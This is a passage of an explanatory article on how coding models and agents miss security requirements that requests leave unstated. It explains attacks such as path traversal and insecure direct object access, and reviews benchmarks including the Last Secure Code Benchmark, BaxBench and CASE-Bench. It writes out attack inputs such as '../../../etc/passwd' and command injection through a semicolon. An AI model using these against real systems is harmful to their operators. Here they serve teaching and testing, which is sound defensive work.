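# How code-generating models handle security requirements that nobody states

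## What an unstated security requirement is

Code-generating models are large language models that write software from a description in ordinary language. Programmers use them to complete single functions and, increasingly, as coding agents that read a project, edit its files and run commands over many steps. The people who write the descriptions usually say what the software should do but not what it must prevent. An implicit security requirement is a security property that the code must have even though the request doesn't mention it.

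Unstated security requirements matter most in vibe coding, where people build software by describing it to an agent and read little or none of the code. The agent then decides how to treat untrusted input and who may access which data. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) observe in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* that the user checks whether the program works but doesn't examine those decisions. Nobody has tampered with the model or asked for dangerous code. Thang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GoodVibe*, list missing checks on outside data, unsafe memory handling and incomplete login logic as typical results of ordinary requests like these.

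Some implicit requirements are much the same in every program. Others are context-dependent, meaning they vary with the codebase, the deployment, the likely attackers, legal duties or earlier decisions.

### One download function in four settings

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that takes a file name and returns that file from a folder of reports.

If the function belongs to a private script, the programmer types the file names and is already allowed to read everything on the disk, so a name that leads out of the folder exposes nothing new. Code that joins the folder and the name and opens the result is enough.

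If the same function is used in a public service with many customers, strangers supply the name, which can make an attack called path traversal possible. MITRE, a US non-profit, describes this weakness in *CWE-22*, an entry in its catalogue of software weaknesses. In its example, a social network keeps each profile in a file named after the user. An attacker gives "../../../etc/passwd" as a user name, each "../" moves one folder up, and the server returns its own password file. The usual defence is to resolve the path to its final form and then check that it is still inside the permitted folder. MITRE also shows two defences that fail, a filter that removes only the first "../" and a check of only the beginning of the path, which "/safe_dir/../important.dat" passes.

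Even a perfect defence against path traversal doesn't stop one customer from requesting another's report, because both reports are in the permitted folder. MITRE's *CWE-639* describes this weakness, in which a user reaches someone else's record by changing an identifier. Its example is a page that lists only the user's own invoices. The database query is protected against injected commands, but anyone who sends a different invoice number gets that invoice, because no code checks whose it is. To fix this, the programmer needs to know who may read each report. It might be only the customer, or also the customer's accountant and the support staff, and general knowledge of programming doesn't settle which.

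Suppose next that the reports are medical files and the operator is a US hospital. eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* lists duties the hospital then has under HIPAA, the US health-privacy statute. The hospital must allow access only to people and programs that have been granted it, give every user a unique name or number, and record and examine activity in the system. It must also have a procedure for getting necessary records in an emergency, so software that refuses every doubtful request can also put the hospital in breach. The regulation labels encryption "addressable", which means the hospital must assess whether the measure is reasonable and document its answer. To find out whether this function must encrypt data, a programmer would therefore have to check the hospital's own documents as well as the regulation.

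In the last setting, the project's reviewers decided months ago that every download must be logged. No law requires this here, and the function works perfectly without it. Organisations write many such rules themselves. The UK Department for Education's *handling files* tells developers to cap each user's storage and to ignore file names from uploads and requests instead of passing them to the system. A model that followed the original request literally by passing the user's file name straight to the operating system would break the rule about file names.

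### Where the missing requirement comes from

The *codebase* is the most accessible source. Projects contain safeguards, pieces of code such as permission checks or bounds checks that enforce a security rule, called the security policy. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of 145 coding tasks built from known vulnerabilities, gives an example from the image library libjpeg-turbo. The task is to write the part of the GIF reader that parses an image's dimensions, and the request does not mention that a dimension may be zero. Without a check for this, a GIF of zero width makes the code divide by zero. The library's other image readers reject zero dimensions, so a programmer who read their code would learn the rule.

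*Deployment and threat model* explain why the private script needs so little. A threat model states what is to be protected, from whom, and which attacks are considered. *Can I Check What I Designed?* (Peldszus, Reiche and colleagues, 2026) illustrates threat modelling with a hospital records system. An expert draws how data moves between doctors, software and database, then goes through a checklist of threats for every element. At the login, for instance, an outsider might pose as a doctor. Cruder schemes sort whole applications by risk. OWASP, a software security foundation, has a verification standard with three levels. According to its *ASVS requirements*, the first level is for first steps, the second is for most applications, and the third is for software of high value or with high assurance or safety needs. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) uses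 a similar manual, in which an organisation rates each application on exposure, sensitive data and impact. The code need not contain any of these ratings.

*Compliance* differs from the threat model because a duty can apply even when nobody expects an attack. Whether it applies may depend on who operates the software. HIPAA binds "covered entities" and their business associates, so the same download function can fall under it at one company and not at another. In the manual Farinha uses, regulation can make a requirement mandatory at any level of risk.

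*Prior review* covers decisions that people on the project have already made, in comments on old changes, in tickets, in meetings, or earlier in the same conversation with the model. Over time, the codebase can come to reflect these decisions too. The day after a team agrees in a meeting to log downloads, a model could not pick up the rule from the code, but it could once a colleague had added logging to five other download functions.

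### How researchers test for it

Researchers who want to know how models handle security when nobody asks for it use a neutral prompt, which describes only functionality and neither encourages nor discourages security. Writing one takes some care, because a precise description of a function can easily reveal how to fix a vulnerability or require the code to have it. Wu and colleagues had five security experts check every clause of their task descriptions for hints in either direction.

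The code then goes through two kinds of test. A functional test checks whether the code does what the programmer asked, for example by requesting january.pdf and comparing the result with the stored file. A security test checks whether an attack on the program succeeds, for example by requesting "../../../etc/passwd" and looking for the password file in the reply. Code that passes the functional tests but fails the security tests is working but vulnerable. Wu and colleagues give the example of a document importer that handles ordinary archives correctly but lets a crafted archive write files outside its directory. A user who tried it on a dozen real documents would not notice the flaw.

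Models should be judged by their joint pass rate, the share of tasks for which their code passes all functional tests and all security tests. A high security score alone does not show success, since an empty program resists every attack. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) adds the less obvious case of a program that never reaches the dangerous step because it returns a constant or silently drops the requested operation.

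A reader also can't work out the joint rate, the share of programs that pass both kinds of test, from the two separate rates. If 80 of 100 programs pass the functional tests and 60 pass the security tests, anywhere from 40 to 60 may pass both.

A security test covers only the attacks its author thought of. If path traversal were the only attack tested, the download function would pass while giving one customer's report to another. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026), a survey, recommends that the check match the threat model the researchers claim to test. Yu and colleagues likewise caution about their own results that a failed attack does not rule out other vulnerabilities.

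Most of these attacks come from public catalogues. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of weakness, such as path traversal. A CVE is a public record of one specific vulnerability in one product, and each vulnerability in the catalogue has one record, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. Many CVEs can involve the same type of weakness, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. CVEs suit benchmark builders because many come with a vulnerable version, a repaired version and a known attack, so the builders can check their tests against both versions. However, a benchmark built from CVEs leaves out flaws that would normally never get one, such as a function that ignores one team's logging rule.

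Static analysis searches source code for suspicious patterns without running or attacking the program. It typically looks for a path from where outside input enters to where that input can do harm. It takes few resources and covers code that no test runs, but its results only roughly match those of an attack. Yu and colleagues used both methods on generated programs that had passed the functional tests. Their static queries missed 40% of the programs that the attacks broke and flagged 27% of the programs that withstood the attacks, though some of that 27% may have had real flaws that the attacks did not trigger.

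Context-dependent requirements are also difficult for analysers to check. Peldszus and colleagues compared 559 checks from 36 analysers with 66 languages for describing a system's security design and found little in common. An analyser may detect that nothing checks ownership before the download, but someone has to specify whether accountants count as owners in that project.

### Security locality and derivability

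Yu and colleagues classified each of their 145 tasks in two ways that make the idea of context more exact. Security locality is how much a secure solution needs from the project. Derivability is where a reader could learn that the security property is required. The last column of the table applies each class to the download function.

| Class | Meaning | Tasks | The download function |
|---|---|---|---|
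| Locality L1 | A generic defence suffices | 41 | Resolve the path and check that it stays in the folder |
| Locality L2 | The code needs a function of the project | 67 | Open the file through the project's own storage function, which keeps customers apart |
| Locality L3 | A project-specific rule decides | 37 | Admit the customer's accountant, refuse the support staff |
| Derivable from the request and the target file | The model has the evidence in front of it | 38 | A comment in the file warns that names come from web visitors |
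| Derivable from other code in the repository | The model must find the evidence | 99 | Every other download function checks ownership first |
| Derivable from neither | The evidence lies outside the code | 8 | Reviewers agreed on logging in a meeting |

The labels L1 to L3 are unrelated to OWASP's three levels, which rank applications by risk. Two experts classified each task independently, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.79 for locality and 0.77 for derivability, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is good for judgements of this kind, but it leaves some borderline cases.

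Locality correlates fairly closely with the type of weakness. Most memory-safety tasks are L1 or L2, because bounds checks look alike in most projects. Access-control tasks are almost all L3. One comes from OpenEMR, an open-source medical records system where any logged-in user could amend a patient's record. The project had a permission for amendments, but it appeared only in another file, where it guarded one panel of the patient page. The file the model had to complete contained a check for a different permission, and the neighbouring pages contained none. General caution does not help much here, because a login check would let in an attacker who has an account, and requiring administrator rights would shut out the clinician whose job is to make the amendment.

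In OpenEMR the requirement was somewhere in the repository, as it was for the 99 tasks in the largest derivability class, so these tasks partly test how well a model searches. For the 8 tasks in the last class, about 6%, nothing in the request, the target file or the relevant project code reveals the requirement. That share comes from disclosed vulnerabilities in open-source projects where the vulnerable code formed one coherent region. I expect it to be higher in a hospital or a bank, where more of the rules are in contracts, policies and meeting minutes.

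 Private organisations keep more of their rules in contracts, policies and minutes, so the share there is probably higher.

### When neither the request nor the code contains the rule

Better programming skill can't close this last gap. Suppose two companies with identical repositories send a model identical requests for the download function. Reviewers at the first company have ruled that the log must name every reader, while those at the second have ruled that it must never name one, because the files are whistleblowers' reports. The model receives the same input both times, so it has the same probability *p* of logging the name. It therefore satisfies the first company with probability *p* and the second with probability 1 − *p*, and these add up to 1 however capable the model is. A better model may know which rule is more common and follow it, but it can reliably satisfy both companies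 only if it asks which rule applies or someone tells it.

Farinha draws the corresponding distinction between two failures that a low benchmark score does not separate. A capability failure occurs when the model could not implement the property, and a specification failure when it could have but did not infer that anyone required it. Missing the logging rule is purely a specification failure, since any model that can write the download function can add a line to a log.

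Writing the strictest possible code does not solve the problem. One of Farinha's generated applications required passwords of at least eight characters and failed a functional test that used "pass1". The task had not stated a minimum length, so the application and the test relied on different assumptions.

Asking works only if the model notices that something is missing. *CONTRA* (2026), which concerns unclear requirements in general, describes agents that silently adopt one plausible interpretation, and reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests how well a coding agent asks questions. The agent questions a simulated client, who has the complete requirements, and must finish asking before it starts building. *SWE-Clar* scores the clarification and the finished software separately. The agent's instructions tell it to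 clarify critical details such as how users start the program and what its inputs and outputs are. A security rule is harder to ask about when nothing in the instructions points to it, because the agent must first suspect that the rule exists.

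## Benchmarks whose instructions never mention security

Several research groups use prompts that don't mention security to measure what models do by default. The most thorough of these tests is the Last Secure Code Benchmark, which Wu and colleagues published in October 2026. They turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 coding tasks, which they gave to six coding agents.

### How the Last Secure Code Benchmark works

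Of the vulnerabilities, 115 came from public CVEs. Five security experts built the other 35, all in Java, from flaws in their own companies' code. The researchers favoured difficult CVEs, from large projects and with fixes that changed many files and lines. The results therefore apply to difficult tasks with a known security pitfall, not to average agent-written code.

Each vulnerability has three tasks, which differ in how much code the researchers removed from the project. In a function task, the agent rewrites the functions that contained the flaw, 155 lines on average. In a file task, it rewrites whole source files, 1,782 lines on average, and in a repository task it rebuilds a larger part of the project, 4,120 lines on average. Despite the name, only 68 of the 150 repository tasks remove all of the project's source code, and nine remove no more than the corresponding file task does.

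One of the Java scenarios is a service that mounts disks by running a system command. Its 322-line specification for the file task describes every part of the command, but not how the program should start it. A programmer can pass the parts as a list or join them into one string for a command shell. Both versions mount disks correctly, but with the string, the shell will also run any command that someone puts after a semicolon in a stored path.

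Wu and colleagues took several rounds to make these specifications neutral. An agent running Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max wrote the drafts with access to the vulnerable project and the tests but not the repair, because they had found that a writer who has seen the repair reveals it. A second agent, which did have the repair, rewrote the clauses until each was true of both the vulnerable and the repaired code. The five experts then reviewed everything. A second expert independently reviewed 30 tasks and reached the same verdict as the first on more than 93% of them.

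The researchers also replaced the tests that came with the CVEs. Many of the old security tests searched the source text for a keyword, so an agent could have passed them by putting the keyword in a comment. Each new security test runs an attack. It had to fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the repaired one, while the functional tests had to pass on both. The researchers also pasted the repair into the vulnerable code as comments, which doesn't change how the program runs, and discarded any task whose security tests then passed.

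The agents had one attempt at each task. They could build and run the project, but they had no network access and could not see the final tests or ask anyone questions.

Several of the paper's authors work in Alibaba's Qwen team, which also supplied computing resources. Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and specifications and was also one of the six models tested. The paper reports no sign that this helped the model, since its results are in the middle of the field. That is weak evidence, because a model that came third might have come fifth on a benchmark made by another team. The expert review and the trial runs do make it unlikely that the tasks themselves are broken.

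### Most of the working code is vulnerable

| Model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Vulnerable share of working code | Scenarios secured at all three scopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 76% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% | 6.7% |
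| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82% | 2.0% |

About three in four of the agents' working solutions contained the vulnerability. The order of the top two models means little, since they differ by two tasks out of 450. Kimi-K3 has the highest functional pass rate of the six models but the lowest joint pass rate.

Taking more steps did not help much either. Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 took about twice as many steps per task as Claude Fable 5 and secured fewer tasks. The models also succeeded on different tasks. At least one of the six secured 198 tasks (44%), but only 19 tasks were secured by all six. Wu and colleagues suggest having a second model review the first one's code. The 44% is an upper limit for that approach, since it assumes that someone always picks a secure answer whenever one of the six models produced it.

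The paper's counts suggest that success at one scope often, though not reliably, carries over to the others, although the paper concludes from the last column of the table that it rarely does. Claude Fable 5 secured 57 scenarios at least once: 18 at all three scopes, 20 at two and 19 at one. If it secured one version of a scenario, it had about a 65% chance of securing any given other version, compared with 25% for tasks in general.

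Wu and colleagues also report that joint pass rates hold steady or rise as the scope grows from a function to a repository, but this is true of only three models. GPT-5.6-Sol improved the most, from 20.0% to 30.7%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 22.7% to 16.0% and the other two fell slightly. They attribute the improvement to the agent's freedom to choose its own design when it writes a whole module. When it fills a small gap, the surrounding code leads it to rebuild the original, including the flaw. This explanation fits GPT-5.6-Sol well but can't be a general rule, since some models did worse at the larger scope.

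### Local checks and unstated policies

The researchers sorted the weaknesses into eight families by what the defence has to do. The table pools all six models.

| Family | Scenarios | Joint pass rate | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 34.3% | 44.2% |
| Path and file handling | 24 | 24.3% | 27.2% |
| Injection | 40 | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Deserialization (rebuilding objects from outside data) | 7 | 19.0% | 19.7% |
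| Access control | 24 | 18.3% | 19.9% |
| Input validation and limits | 16 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Information exposure | 8 | 0.7% | 0.8% |

In the memory-safety tasks, the defence is usually a check next to the code that needs it. One task comes from the image library libheif, where some images refer to other images. The agent had to write a function that follows these references, and a malicious file can contain an image whose list of references is empty. Five of the six models handled the empty list correctly. Qwen3.8-Max never discussed the danger but wrote a loop that stops when the list runs out, as most programmers would.

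Defences that depend on a policy are at the other end. One example is the defence against server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch something for them. LocalAI, a program for running AI models, installs models from an address that the user supplies, which may point to a file on the server. The specification told the agent to strip the prefix from such an address, follow any symbolic links and read the file. The repaired version also checks that the file is inside the models folder. None of the six models tested added that check, so a user could obtain the server's password file.

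Wu and colleagues conclude that agents secure code as a side effect of writing it well, rather than by thinking about how people will use and attack it. The two cases fit this reading well, but there are reasons to accept only part of it.

Models that are better at writing working code do not always write more secure code. Kimi-K3 is the clearest example, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's working code is secure about as often as Qwen3.8-Max's, despite a functional pass rate 16 points lower. Even in memory safety, more than half of the working programs lacked the defence. Models also did not consistently do better when the defence was local to the code. The usual protection against SQL injection, in which an attacker smuggles commands into a database query, is a standard way of writing the query, yet only 19.4% of attempts at those tasks passed both the functional and security tests. The figure was 20.4%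 for incorrect authorization, where the project's own rules decide who may do what.

Some defences were also clearly deliberate. In the disk-mounting task, Claude Fable 5 passed the command's parts as a list and explained, without being asked, that this prevented command injection through stored values.

The claim that agents fail to think about deployment has better support, although it depends heavily on 15 scenarios. The 0.7% for information exposure is one success in 144 attempts, and the 2.4% for server-side request forgery is three in 126. One of the failures is also hard to blame on a hidden policy, because knowing that passwords should stay out of reports takes no inside knowledge of the project. In syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software, the agent had to define a configuration section with a field called "password". All six models followed the project's convention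 and labelled the field like its neighbours, which caused syft to print the password in its reports. Claude Fable 5 checked that the section appeared in the output and reported this as correct.

### The effect of one sentence about security

If the agents could write the defences but didn't realise anyone wanted them, a reminder should help. Wu and colleagues reran four models on all 450 tasks, adding a final sentence that asked for code that worked "while also being secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

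| Model | Functional, before and after | Joint, before and after | Vulnerable share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% | 72% → 47% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% | 75% → 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% | 76% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% | 76% → 73% |

Without the reminder, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote working code for 401 of the 450 tasks, but 290 of those programs (72%) were vulnerable. With the reminder, a single sentence that named no weakness or defence, it wrote working code for 394 tasks, and 186 of those programs (47%) were vulnerable. The reminder raised the number of working programs that were also secure from 111 to 208.

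A large part of the default failure is therefore a specification failure in Farinha's sense, meaning that the model could have written the defence but did not treat it as required. This also counts against the idea that security is only a by-product of good code, since the sentence barely changed how much of the code worked.

With the reminder, the three models that improved reached joint pass rates of about 50% in deserialization, path handling and memory safety, but their rates for information exposure and server-side request forgery remained among the lowest. The paper interprets the remaining failures as a sign that models lack knowledge of secure coding. That may be true of some failures, but a request for secure code doesn't specify which files a LocalAI user may read, and the syft case suggests that an agent can miss a danger it would recognise if someone pointed it out.

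Models seem to find it much easier to recognise secure code than to write it. Damie, Makhanu and colleagues (2026), in *TOSSS*, showed 14 models two versions of a function, one from before a vulnerability was repaired and one from after, and asked which they preferred. Guessing would pick the repaired version half the time. On 500 pairs in C and C++, the four best models picked it 86% to 88% of the time, though the question did not mention security. Asking explicitly for the more secure version raised the average over all 14 models by only about two points. The task is easier than programming because the repair is already written and the model only has to choose it. Some of the models may also have seen the repairs in training.

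### Three other benchmarks

The Last Secure Code Benchmark is one of several that run both functional and security tests on the same code. Their scores are not directly comparable because they use different tasks and tested models released at different times.

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests models on writing complete web backends, the parts of web applications that run on the server. Its 392 tasks combine 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks. One application is a calculator that receives a formula and returns the result. The quickest solution passes the formula to a Python function that runs any code it receives, so an attacker can send a program instead of a formula. An attacker can also send a formula so large that calculating it ties up the server.

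The attacks in BaxBench cover an average of 3.3 types of weakness per application, while most benchmarks test for one. For some applications, the testers also open the database afterwards to see how the program stored passwords. The model starts from an empty project, so the benchmark can't test whether the model learns a rule from existing code. The best joint pass rate was 37%, by OpenAI's o3-mini, and attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs. These results are for models from early 2025 and are weak evidence about current ones.

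SusVibes resembles everyday work on an existing project more closely. Zhao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built it from Python projects in which someone had repaired a vulnerability. An agent adds a feature to one of these projects, and the benchmark checks the result with tests based on the repair. Wu and colleagues found that one of these security tests checks for a call to a particular protective function. An agent that protected the program in another way could fail such a test, although Zhao and colleagues revised their tests to reduce this problem.

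Endor Labs, a software security company, has since rerun SusVibes on newer agents. Compagna (2026), in *Agent Security League*, describes 200 tasks and 13 agent-model combinations. Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?* reports that about 83% of the generated code is vulnerable. That figure doesn't measure how much of the other 17% works, so it is not a joint pass rate.

For *SecureVibeBench*, formerly SecureAgentBench, Chen, Huang and colleagues traced 105 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects to the change that first introduced each one, whereas most benchmarks start from the repair. They gave the agent the project as it stood at that moment, so it faces the same job as the programmer who made the mistake. The testers attack the result to see whether the old vulnerability is back, then use static analysis to look for new ones. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, the agent framework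 SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with a joint pass rate of 23.8%.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent or model writes | Security check | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | 450, in seven languages | Functions, files or a source tree | Attack on one known weakness | 25.1% joint, Claude Fable 5 |
| BaxBench | 392, in six languages | A new web backend | Attacks on several weaknesses | 37% joint, o3-mini |
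| SusVibes | 200 in the newer version, in Python | A feature in an existing project | Tests based on the repair | About 83% of code vulnerable |
| SecureVibeBench | 105, in C and C++ | Changes across several files | Attack plus static analysis | 23.8% joint, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

### The study that Checkmarx funded

In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of the publication The Weather Report tested two of Google's Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 200 tasks from SusVibes and CyberSecEval, an older benchmark of short snippets. Checkmarx, which sells application security products, paid for the study and said that it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 83% to 95% of the solutions worked, but only 24% to 36% both worked and avoided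 the weakness that the task was designed to expose. An earlier generation of models had solved 44% to 61% of the tasks correctly. The model that most often wrote correct code ranked lowest for security in one of the tests, as Kimi-K3 did in Wu and colleagues' study.

Kabanov also tried several ways of improving the results, one of which was telling the model to follow security best practice. This added only one to eight percentage points on the repository tasks, whereas three of the four models in the Last Secure Code Benchmark gained 15 to 21 points from the reminder. The two studies used different wording, tasks and models, so the size of the effect in one is a poor guide to what a reminder will do elsewhere.

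Having the model write a threat model before the code worked better, raising the joint pass rate to between 43% and 49%. Adding a separate security review afterwards raised it to between 47% and 56%. The two steps together used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone. The models received no new facts about the deployment, so they must have been able to infer many of the missing requirements from what they already had. In several cases that Kabanov examined, however, a model named exactly the right defence in its plan and then wrote the code without it.

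### Veracode's series

Veracode, another security company, has repeated much the same test since 2025, so its results can be compared over time. In the test, described in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), a model completes a function from a comment that describes what it should do. There are 80 such tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four weaknesses, and every function can be written securely or insecurely. Veracode's own static analysis then checks the code for that task's weakness.

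These scores are therefore security pass rates, not joint pass rates. Veracode reports whether the code is syntactically correct, but syntactically correct code can still do the wrong thing. The security results come from a static analyser, whose findings can differ from the results of an actual attack.

The average score was 55% in spring 2026. In July, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) gave it as 56%, with GPT-5.5 highest at 68%. In the October edition the average was 62%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place at 73%. That is one point above the best score a year earlier, a difference of less than one task in a test of 80. Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini, and Veracode's *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026) gives the same figure for the previous year's leader. Veracode's press release (2026) called 73% a record but put the previous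 high at 68%.

The rise in the average is also uncertain. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, points out that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so the newer models may account for part of it. He also found that the October averages are inconsistent. They are about 50% across the four weaknesses and about 53% across the four languages, but 62% overall. If every combination has five tasks, all three should be equal for the same models. The spring figures have a similar gap, with 49% by weakness and 55% overall. Perhaps the breakdowns include older models, but Vonk found no explanation in what Veracode published.

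| Weakness | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |

Models' results vary much more between types of weakness than over time. Cross-site scripting puts an attacker's script in a page that other people view, and log injection lets an attacker write false entries into a log. Veracode argues that models do well where a familiar pattern is enough, and badly where they have to follow data from the user through the program. This resembles the contrast between local checks and policies. Another, simpler reason may be that a model completing a single function often can't see whether an earlier step has already cleaned the input. A careful programmer would have the same difficulty.

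The ranking of weaknesses also changes with the tasks used. In Veracode's test, models avoided SQL injection far more often than cross-site scripting. In the Last Secure Code Benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that working code was secure in 24% of the SQL injection tasks and 35% of the cross-site scripting tasks. These figures come from only eight and six scenarios, respectively, all based on real programming mistakes. Still, it is unwise to infer from a weakness's name how well a model will handle it in a given project.

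### Memorised code, untested flaws and nobody to ask

Public vulnerabilities are imperfect test material because a model may have seen the project during training. The experts who worked with Wu and colleagues examined 20 failed attempts by each model and found that GPT-5.6-Sol often rebuilt the original code from memory, including its vulnerability, and that Claude Fable 5 copied original code word for word more than any other model. A model can therefore score low because it remembers the vulnerable code, or high because it remembers the repaired version. Training on the benchmark tasks themselves would make the scores even harder to interpret.

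The 35 Java scenarios partly test whether memorised flaws explain the low scores, because they come from company code that the models are less likely to have seen. Pooled over the six models, the joint pass rate was 17.8% for Java and 21.3% for all tasks. Memorised flaws therefore can't be the main reason for the low scores, unless the Java tasks were much harder. The Java tasks do include a disproportionate number of server-side request forgery and deserialization cases. Claude Fable 5 is an exception, with 34% in Java and about 22% in the other languages, as one would expect if memorised public code lowered its scores in those languages.

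All of these joint pass rates probably include some programs with undetected security flaws. The Last Secure Code Benchmark tests each program only against attacks on one known weakness. BaxBench and SecureVibeBench reduce the problem with additional attacks and static analysis, but neither can rule out further flaws.

The scores also don't show whether people would do better. Each CVE task exists because a programmer once wrote the vulnerable version, so the original code would score zero for security. A fair comparison would give the same specifications to programmers who have not seen the vulnerability.

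Those specifications also differ from the requests in vibe coding. The instructions for a function task are about 250 lines long and cover inputs, outputs, errors and side effects. An agent could reasonably assume that such a document is complete, and the experts found that Kimi-K3 did assume this and left out whatever the specification did not spell out. With a two-line request, it would have had to decide far more for itself, and these benchmarks don't show whether that would make it more or less careful.

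Finally, the agents had no user to ask. In the LocalAI task, a good engineer might have asked which folders the server was allowed to read from. An agent gets no credit for noticing that question, and it passes the tests only if its code matches the answer the project's maintainers eventually chose. This hardly matters for a generic flaw such as command injection, since almost nobody wants strangers to run commands on their server. But when the right behaviour depends on the project, an agent can fail a test either because it never considered the issue or because it did and guessed wrong.

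## Experiments that change which project code the model sees

When a coding agent writes vulnerable code in a real project, it may never have seen the project's safeguard, or may have seen it and not used it. The joint pass rate is equally low in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers give a model the same task several times and change only the project code that comes with it.

Yu and colleagues ran such an experiment with CASE-Bench, their benchmark of 145 tasks. Each task uses a real project as it stood just before its developers repaired a vulnerability. The researchers cut out the vulnerable code, usually about ten lines, and asked a model to write the missing code from a neutral description. The model always received the file with the gap, while the researchers varied the context, meaning the other project code in the prompt. Six models attempted every task three times under each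 of 19 conditions, which produced 49,590 programs.

In 51 tasks, the original repair also changed other files, and the experiment leaves those files vulnerable. That could have made some tasks impossible, so a reviewer who had not seen the repair tried to write a secure solution inside the gap. The reviewer succeeded in 143 tasks, and in the other two the developers' own code for the gap was enough.

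### Why a search for similar code misses the rule

The median project in CASE-Bench has about 1.1 million tokens, the word fragments that models read. Only 6% of the projects fit into a 128,000-token prompt, so most need a method for selecting which code the model sees. Eleven of the selection methods come from published research or widely used coding tools, and all of them are designed to help the model write code that works. Some search for code that shares words or meaning with the code around the gap. Others follow the file's imports, or let the model write a draft and then search for code similar to it. One has Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, choose the code.

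These methods search the project using the request and the surrounding code, which describe what the missing code does. The security rule that the missing code must follow is often somewhere else, such as in a central access-control module, and shares few words with it. For a page that edits records, the most similar code is another page that edits records. If the programmers forgot the permission check on that page, the search gives the model a bad example.

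Supplying similar code does help when that code happens to contain the required security check. In the libjpeg-turbo task, the GIF reader must reject zero dimensions. Four methods supplied context without such a check, and GPT-5.4 wrote working but vulnerable code in every run. A fifth method supplied the project's Targa image reader, which rejects zero dimensions. GPT-5.4 reproduced the check, and its code was secure in every run.

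Two more methods are designed for security. CodeGuarder adds general advice drawn from vulnerability databases. Source-sink slicing traces untrusted data from the point where it reaches the missing code to a sensitive operation, such as a database write, and collects the conditions that determine whether the program reaches that operation. A permission check is such a condition, so the method can find one whatever its name.

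For comparison, security experts marked the relevant safeguards and the data path in each project by hand. The experts knew the vulnerability, so no ordinary tool could supply this context.

### What each kind of context added

| Context added to the target file | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Working but vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 12.6% | 44.3% |
| Code with matching words (CCEval-BM25) | 60.3% | 11.5% | 48.8% |
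| Several searches combined (ProCC-Multi) | 65.1% | 14.9% | 50.2% |
| Code picked by Claude Code | 63.8% | 16.3% | 47.5% |
| As much of the project as fits in 128,000 tokens | 60.9% | 12.1% | 48.8% |
| General security knowledge (CodeGuarder) | 58.8% | 16.8% | 42.0% |
| Path from untrusted input to sensitive operation | 61.2% | 18.1% | 43.1% |
| Safeguards and path marked by experts | 62.3% | 24.8% | 37.5% |

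The eleven functionality-oriented methods raised the functional pass rate by up to 8.2 points. They raised the joint pass rate by at most 3.7 points, and four of them lowered it. None of these changes in the joint rate was statistically significant, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 5.6 points or larger, so some of the small gains may be real.

With this kind of context, the model wrote more working programs, and about the same proportion of them were vulnerable. That proportion was 78% with the target file alone and 77% with ProCC-Multi, which raised the functional rate most.

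Tracing the data path added 5.5 points to the joint rate, compared with 12.2 points for the experts' context. Path tracing used only about 4,100 tokens of project code on average and gave a statistically significant gain over the target file alone, while 118,000 tokens of unselected code lowered the joint rate slightly. Security-themed code from an unrelated project changed the rate by only 0.3 points, so security vocabulary alone probably doesn't explain the improvement from path tracing. However, the difference between path tracing and the unrelated code was not statistically significant.

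The gains depend on how much project-specific information a secure solution needs. Where a generic defence is enough, even the experts' context added only 3.8 points. Where security depends on a project-specific rule, Claude Code's selection added 0.8 points, path tracing 7.4 and the experts' context 17.0. Access control followed the same pattern, with a joint rate of 2.0% with the target file alone, 3.1% with general security knowledge, 9.3% with path tracing and 17.6% with the experts' context. CodeGuarder did better than path tracing on memory safety, where similar checks suit most projects.

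### Removing one safeguard or adding one bad example

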